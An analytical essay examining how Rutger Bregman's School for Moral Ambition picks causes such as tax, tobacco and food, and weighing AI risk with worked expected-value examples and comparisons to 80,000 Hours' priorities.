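Lamers's team recommends an international minimum tax, a pioneering country that others can copy, and better registers of who owns what. As signs of progress, the School cites a Brazilian proposal, a G20 agreement to work on a global standard and the plans of France's prime minister, Michel Barnier, though parliament had voted him out five months before the article appeared. The School calls the risk that rich people will move abroad a legitimate concern, but doesn't estimate how much revenue their leaving would cost.

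Of these causes, tax has the weakest claim to being "sorely overlooked". The School advertises that four in five Americans support taxing the rich more, and van Putten describes "remarkable political breakthroughs" on tax. Van Putten argues that campaigners lack experienced lawyers and economists because private firms can pay several times as much. On that reading, these specialist jobs are overlooked even though the cause is popular.

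### Whether Bregman distrusts systemic change

These fellowships are hard to reconcile with Jacobin's charge that Bregman is too suspicious of systemic change. Banning cigarettes, rewriting farm subsidies and setting a global minimum tax for billionaires would all change laws that govern whole industries or economies. None of the fellowships depends on individuals solving these problems through their own shopping or donations.

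Jacobin was reviewing the book, and Oxford Political Review's *‘Moral Ambition’ Is Too Ambitious, and Not Ambitious Enough* makes a similar complaint about it, that it is full of entrepreneurs and leaves out government. That seems overstated even for the book, since one of its heroes, Thomas Clarkson, campaigned until Britain outlawed the slave trade in 1807. The criticism fits the School's methods better than its aims, because the School does try to change laws, but by placing selected professionals in advocacy groups, and it does little to organise voters, trade unions or parties.

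The Oxford reviewer also objects that Bregman ignores trade-offs and doesn't justify his goals to people who don't share them. Abolishing tobacco, for example, needs a justification that smokers could accept. On food, the School promises a transition that leaves no consumer, farmer or community behind, but some livestock farmers would surely lose if people ate much less meat. A fuller account would include how many would lose and what they are owed.

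Bregman holds that winning is a moral duty, even when people do the right thing for the wrong reasons. Clarkson, for example, won support by publicising the deaths of British sailors on slave ships after appeals about the slaves themselves had failed. Writing in the Catholic magazine Commonweal in April 2026, Regina Munch was uneasy about the kind of person such tactics produce. The Protein Project, which grew out of the School's food fellowship, takes a similar approach, promoting new proteins to European politicians as a route to competitiveness, farmer prosperity and self-sufficiency. The animals may still benefit, but an outsider can't easily tell from the public argument why the School chose the cause.

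### Talent, money and public appeal

The School says openly that the available talent shapes its choices, but it is less explicit about the role of money. According to *A movement of ambitious idealists*, individuals and foundations fund the School, and it accepts nothing from governments or corporate sponsors. Longterm Wiki's *The School for Moral Ambition* records a two-year grant of €400,000 from Open Philanthropy in May 2025 for the European protein fellowship. That would pay for about 14 full stipends at current Belgian rates.

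The grant can't explain why the School chose food, because the first food fellows had already finished by the time it was made. It may help explain why 21 of the 42 current fellows work on food, but that is an inference. Donors clearly influence the American programme, where fellows who can't raise the money can't take up a placement, however well their cause scores.

Public appeal probably also influenced the choices, though the School doesn't list it as a criterion. Bregman wants a broader movement than effective altruism, and cigarette companies and untaxed billionaires are familiar opponents. Factory farming is a harder subject for many people, which may be why the School recruits for a "food transition", although its home page names factory farming directly.

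## AI risk: what the test says and what Bregman says

AI risk is the chance of very large harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control, misuse, and an extreme concentration of power. Rutger Bregman used to think little of it as a cause. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), he recalls meeting young researchers who had devoted their careers to the danger of rogue AI and thinking "what a waste of talent". 80,000 Hours had been encouraging people to do that work since about 2016, using nearly the same three criteria as his, so the disagreement was about the facts that people put into the test.

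### What Bregman has said

Bregman discussed AI in the last of his four BBC Reith Lectures. He gave it at Stanford University on 11 November 2025, and the BBC scheduled the broadcast for 17 December. According to the Corporations and Society Initiative's *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*, he compared the present to the years after the atomic bomb and said that "a revolutionary technology is threatening our very existence".

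Much of Bregman's argument concerns a more familiar harm, addiction. In *Tempering the power of the machine*, a newspaper extract from the lectures, he says big tech first captured people's attention and will next go after their affection, through AI companions that tell them what they want to hear. He compares this with alcohol in the 19th century, when sellers faced no age limits or advertising rules and drinkers spent their wages in taverns. The temperance movement saw addiction as a loss of the power to choose, and campaigned for higher taxes, stricter licensing and eventually prohibition. Bregman warns Silicon Valley that it is "awakening a dragon" and could provoke an equally fierce movement. He adds that people favour more regulation of AI by three to one.

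The parallel fits addictive apps better than existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival). Drinkers' families could see the harm at home, but nobody has yet seen an AI escape human control and kill millions of people. A campaign to prevent that therefore has to rely on forecasts.

Bregman also discussed existential risk with the podcaster Sam Harris in *Better Things & Better People* (June 2025). He was more hopeful about AI's effect on jobs, and suggested in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Can AI Lead Us to the Good Life?* (2025) that the end of work might not be such a bad thing.

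By early June 2026, Bregman was writing mostly about security and power. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, he compares left-wing AI sceptics to climate deniers. He describes how David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested an unreleased chatbot for its developer, and it explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release the pathogen. He also cites the British government's AI Security Institute, which found that two new AI systems could exploit critical weaknesses in the computers that run essential services.

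Bregman argues that the "deepest risk" of AI is power. Rulers historically gave people rights because they needed their taxes, labour and military service. In many oil states, rulers get their money from oil instead, so they can ignore their citizens. If AI does most of the work, its owners may be able to ignore everyone else. Bregman takes this idea, the "intelligence curse", from the researchers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine.

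Bregman nevertheless rejects a moratorium, because he expects that companies would move their data centres elsewhere and autocracies would take the lead. He wants more AI expertise inside governments, international treaties and much more computing power in Europe.

In November Bregman went further and told readers to panic, after comparing the records of sceptics and worriers. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 predictions by the sceptic Ed Zitron and found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots. He later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Bregman says the world is five months ahead of the scenario's timeline. He also cites the research group METR, which found that the AI company Anthropic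 is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI.

This is good evidence that AI is advancing very quickly, but weaker evidence that AI will kill people, because the predictions that came true were about what AI could do and how many people would use it. One sceptic and one worrier are also a small sample.

Bregman doesn't rank AI against his other causes in any of these statements. He comes closest in the June essay, where he calls AI the most important shift of our lifetimes and says that denying its risks could prove more disastrous than climate denial. But he uses superlatives for other problems too. On The Great Simplification in 2025, he called the suffering of animals "arguably one of the greatest moral atrocities of today" and said that society's shallow definition of success might be its fundamental problem. He doesn't explain how he would choose between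 these problems.

### The School's newest cause

The School for Moral Ambition added AI to its causes between spring and late summer 2026. In March, it listed tax, tobacco and food as "the three we're starting with", and in April van Putten wrote about fellowships in only those three. By August, the school's *Policy Expert AI in Europe* called AI "our newest cause".

The School for Moral Ambition gives a short reason on its home page: AI capabilities are doubling every three months, the United States controls 74 percent of the world's computing power and Europe less than 7 percent, and whoever owns that power gets to write the rules. Bregman uses the same three figures in his June essay. The figures support the claim that the problem is sizable, but they don't show that it is solvable or that too few people work on it.

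The job advertisements give more reasons to think Europe can do something. Every advanced AI chip passes through machines built in the Netherlands, European rules affect companies far outside the European market, and other middle-sized powers are looking for partners. The School for Moral Ambition accepts that Europe can't decide alone whether the most powerful AI systems are safe. The scenarios that worry it most, according to its *Program Assistant AI in Europe*, are AI-enabled attacks on public infrastructure and dependencies that other countries could use as leverage against Europe.

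That makes the School's cause narrower than AI risk as a whole. Dependence on American companies could hurt Europe even if their systems were perfectly safe, and Europeans could own half the world's chips without preventing an AI from escaping human control. As with farming and climate change, the score for size must cover only the narrower problem.

The School advertised for two employees to join van Putten in a team of three from November, instead of placing fellows. Their work includes connecting experts with officials, writing opinion articles and organising closed-door dinners. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed one of the jobs under "AI safety & policy", so at least some effective altruists see the programme as part of their field.

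### Size depends on a probability

The number of people malaria kills each year is roughly known, but the size of AI risk depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and people disagree enormously about that. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, reports that serious people put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 percent, and some at one in four. Jerry Kaplan told Lehmann that the "doomers" are wrong and that the real risks lie elsewhere (*AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, 2026).

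If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing all eight billion people within ten years, the expected toll averages 80 million deaths a year, ten times that of tobacco. At a probability of 1 percent, AI would equal tobacco, and at about 0.08 percent it would equal malaria. Someone can therefore think a catastrophe very unlikely and still call AI risk sizable. But we can't determine from data whether the probability is 1 percent or 0.1 percent, and at 0.1 percent the expected toll would be only a tenth of tobacco's.

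Counting future generations widens the gap, because extinction would also prevent their births. If 100 billion people would otherwise be born, and each counts as much as a person alive today, the loss is 13.5 times as great as it is for the living alone. AI would then equal tobacco at an extinction probability of about 0.07 percent.

AI could be a sizable problem even if it never caused extinction. An attack on a power grid could kill people long before any AI escaped control, and the loss of political power that Bregman fears could affect billions of people without killing them. That loss is harder to compare with malaria because there is no agreed way to convert lost democracy into lost years of life.

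### Proven solutions and expected progress

AI risk does badly on the test if "solvable" requires a proven approach, but it may do well if "solvable" refers to expected progress, which is closer to effective altruism's "tractability".

All the AI figures in this example are invented. The world spends $1 billion on AI safety, and a donor is considering whether to add another $1 billion or buy malaria nets, which save a life for about every $5,000 spent.

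| Invented figures | Hopeful case | Slower progress | Smaller risk | Slower progress and smaller risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills eight billion people | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of that risk removed by the extra money | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Lives saved, on average | 800,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost per life | $1,250 | $12,500 | $12,500 | $125,000 |

In the hopeful case, the extra $1 billion only reduces the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, yet it saves lives at a quarter of the cost of nets. The donor would never find out whether the money had worked. There would probably have been no catastrophe anyway, and if one came, it would most likely have come without the money too. Researchers can measure the effect of nets by comparing villages that received them with villages that didn't.

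Some parts of the problem can be tested. Government experts can check whether a new model can break into critical systems, as the British institute did in April 2026. It assessed two models, including Mythos, whose developer, Anthropic, limited access to a small group of cyber-defenders. This shows that a company will sometimes hold back a dangerous product. But Bregman points out that "conscience is not a policy" and that no regulator required Anthropic to limit access.

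Bregman's call for more European computing power is harder to defend as a way of reducing AI risk. The Future Society has gathered the arguments for a large build-out and finds that they depend on unsettled questions. Supporters say a build-out would give Europe more influence over international rules and better defences. It could also make the problem worse by adding another competitor to the race that Bregman fears. The table leaves out that possibility, since the money does some good in all four of its cases.

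Bregman ends the video version of his November essay by asking viewers to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety organisations and talk about the subject. In *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, Foster (2026) finds this absurdly mild for a threat of extinction and contrasts it with the armed fight of anarchists against fascism in Spain. But high stakes don't make drastic action effective, and violence against AI companies would hurt people and probably discredit the cause.

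The estimated value of a phone call depends on how much of the risk it removes, which nobody could ever check. If it removed a billionth of the 1 percent risk in the table, it would save 0.08 lives on average, as many as giving $400 for nets. Almost any action would look worthwhile if its supporters could choose such a number freely.

### Attention, money and staff

American technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, largely on AI infrastructure, according to Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance*. Spending on AI safety is harder to total, partly because it depends on what counts. A narrow count might include only research on keeping advanced AI under human control, while a broader one might add cybersecurity, policy work and the safety teams at AI companies. The School's home page and job advertisements contain no estimate of the money or staff already devoted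 to the problem.

If the AI safety field spends $1 billion a year, those companies outspend it by about 400 to one. If it spends $4 billion, it has about as much money as malaria work, and an extra dollar would expand either field by about the same percentage, even though the companies would still outspend AI safety by 100 to one. Like the tobacco industry's turnover, spending on AI development shows how strong the opposing pressure is, and perhaps how little time is left, but not how neglected the problem is.

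Public attention is also a poor guide to whether AI risk is overlooked. In June, Bregman complained that no major news site had put the announcement of Mythos on its front page. By September, Oliver couldn't look at the news or social media without seeing another terrifying claim about AI. So AI risk is no longer overlooked in the everyday sense. News coverage can help pass laws, but it doesn't by itself produce people who can test a model or draft a regulation.

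Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said on the group's podcast in 2026 that organisations it considers effective report a lack of people to handle operations, such as management and accounting. Todd also sees a great need for communicators and for people in policy and government, and thinks newcomers can move into such jobs within a couple of months. These are the "talented generalists" whom the School recruits, so AI risk may suit the School better than malaria does, even if the AI risk field has plenty of money.

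Todd also says that AI is becoming less neglected. Someone who spends ten years building a career in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, but would enter a more crowded field, perhaps too late. Todd advises aiming for the point where the gain from more experience no longer makes up for the falling value of extra help. The School's checklist does not include timing, which matters much less for malaria because there will also be children to protect next year.

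### Why 80,000 Hours puts AI first

Todd's new book, also called *80,000 Hours*, recommends AI as the top area to work on, especially the risks of losing control of AI systems and of AI giving a few people extreme power. On the podcast, Todd said loss of control was probably the most important and neglected of these problems. The book also lists engineered pandemics and newer questions, such as whether AI systems can be sentient.

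The ranking rests on a forecast about AI research. Todd expects that once AI can do this research itself, each leading company will be able to run the equivalent of about 10 million researchers, roughly a thousand times today's workforce. The research group Forethought thinks this could plausibly compress five years of progress into one. People might then lose control of systems that act faster than anyone can supervise, and a single company might command more labour than all human workers provide today. Todd quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who estimates a 60 percent chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. Anthropic benefits from such expectations, though Todd has heard similar views at its competitors.

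Someone can accept the same criteria and still rank AI lower. In the table, cutting either the risk or the expected progress by a factor of ten makes nets the better choice. Counting 100 billion future people makes AI the better choice again, lowering the cost from $12,500 to about $900 per life. Todd considers it possible that progress will stall for several decades, and a donor who expects that could reasonably pay for nets now and return to AI later. A reader who gives animals substantial weight might put factory farming above both.

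### The objection that the test favours familiar problems

A test that asks for convincing evidence seems bound to favour problems that have already happened. Malaria kills people every year, so researchers can try a remedy and measure how many lives it saves. They cannot do this before the first catastrophe of a new kind, and by the time the evidence is convincing it may be too late. 80,000 Hours observes that people rarely prepare for novel disasters and tend to buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake. The lack of a precedent may therefore explain both why a problem is overlooked and why it fails on "solvable".

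The reply is that well-intentioned, plausible programmes often fail. 80,000 Hours itself describes Scared Straight, an American programme that showed young offenders life in prison to frighten them out of crime. More than 30 states adopted it, and a film about it won awards. Participants committed fewer crimes afterwards, but they improved less than similar young people who hadn't taken part. One American institute estimated that every dollar spent on the programme caused more than $200 of harm. Without that comparison, Scared Straight would still look like a success. A harmful AI policy could look successful for years, because we can't compare our world with one that didn't adopt it.

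Both arguments have force, but the School can't consistently use the second to exclude AI. It already campaigns to abolish the tobacco industry and reduce meat consumption without evidence that any country has succeeded at either. Bregman told The Great Simplification that doing good resembles venture capital, where one investment may bring most of a portfolio's return and it is hard to predict which one.

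It is more reasonable to ask for evidence about each step of the argument. Researchers can check whether forecasters have been right about AI's abilities, whether safety tests catch dangerous behaviour and whether officials change a rule after hearing from experts. The School has made a start. Its new programme assistant is supposed to keep "a live list of the claims our strategy depends on" and to know which of them would change the School's plans if wrong. The list will be a much stronger safeguard if the School writes down beforehand which findings would make it abandon the programme.
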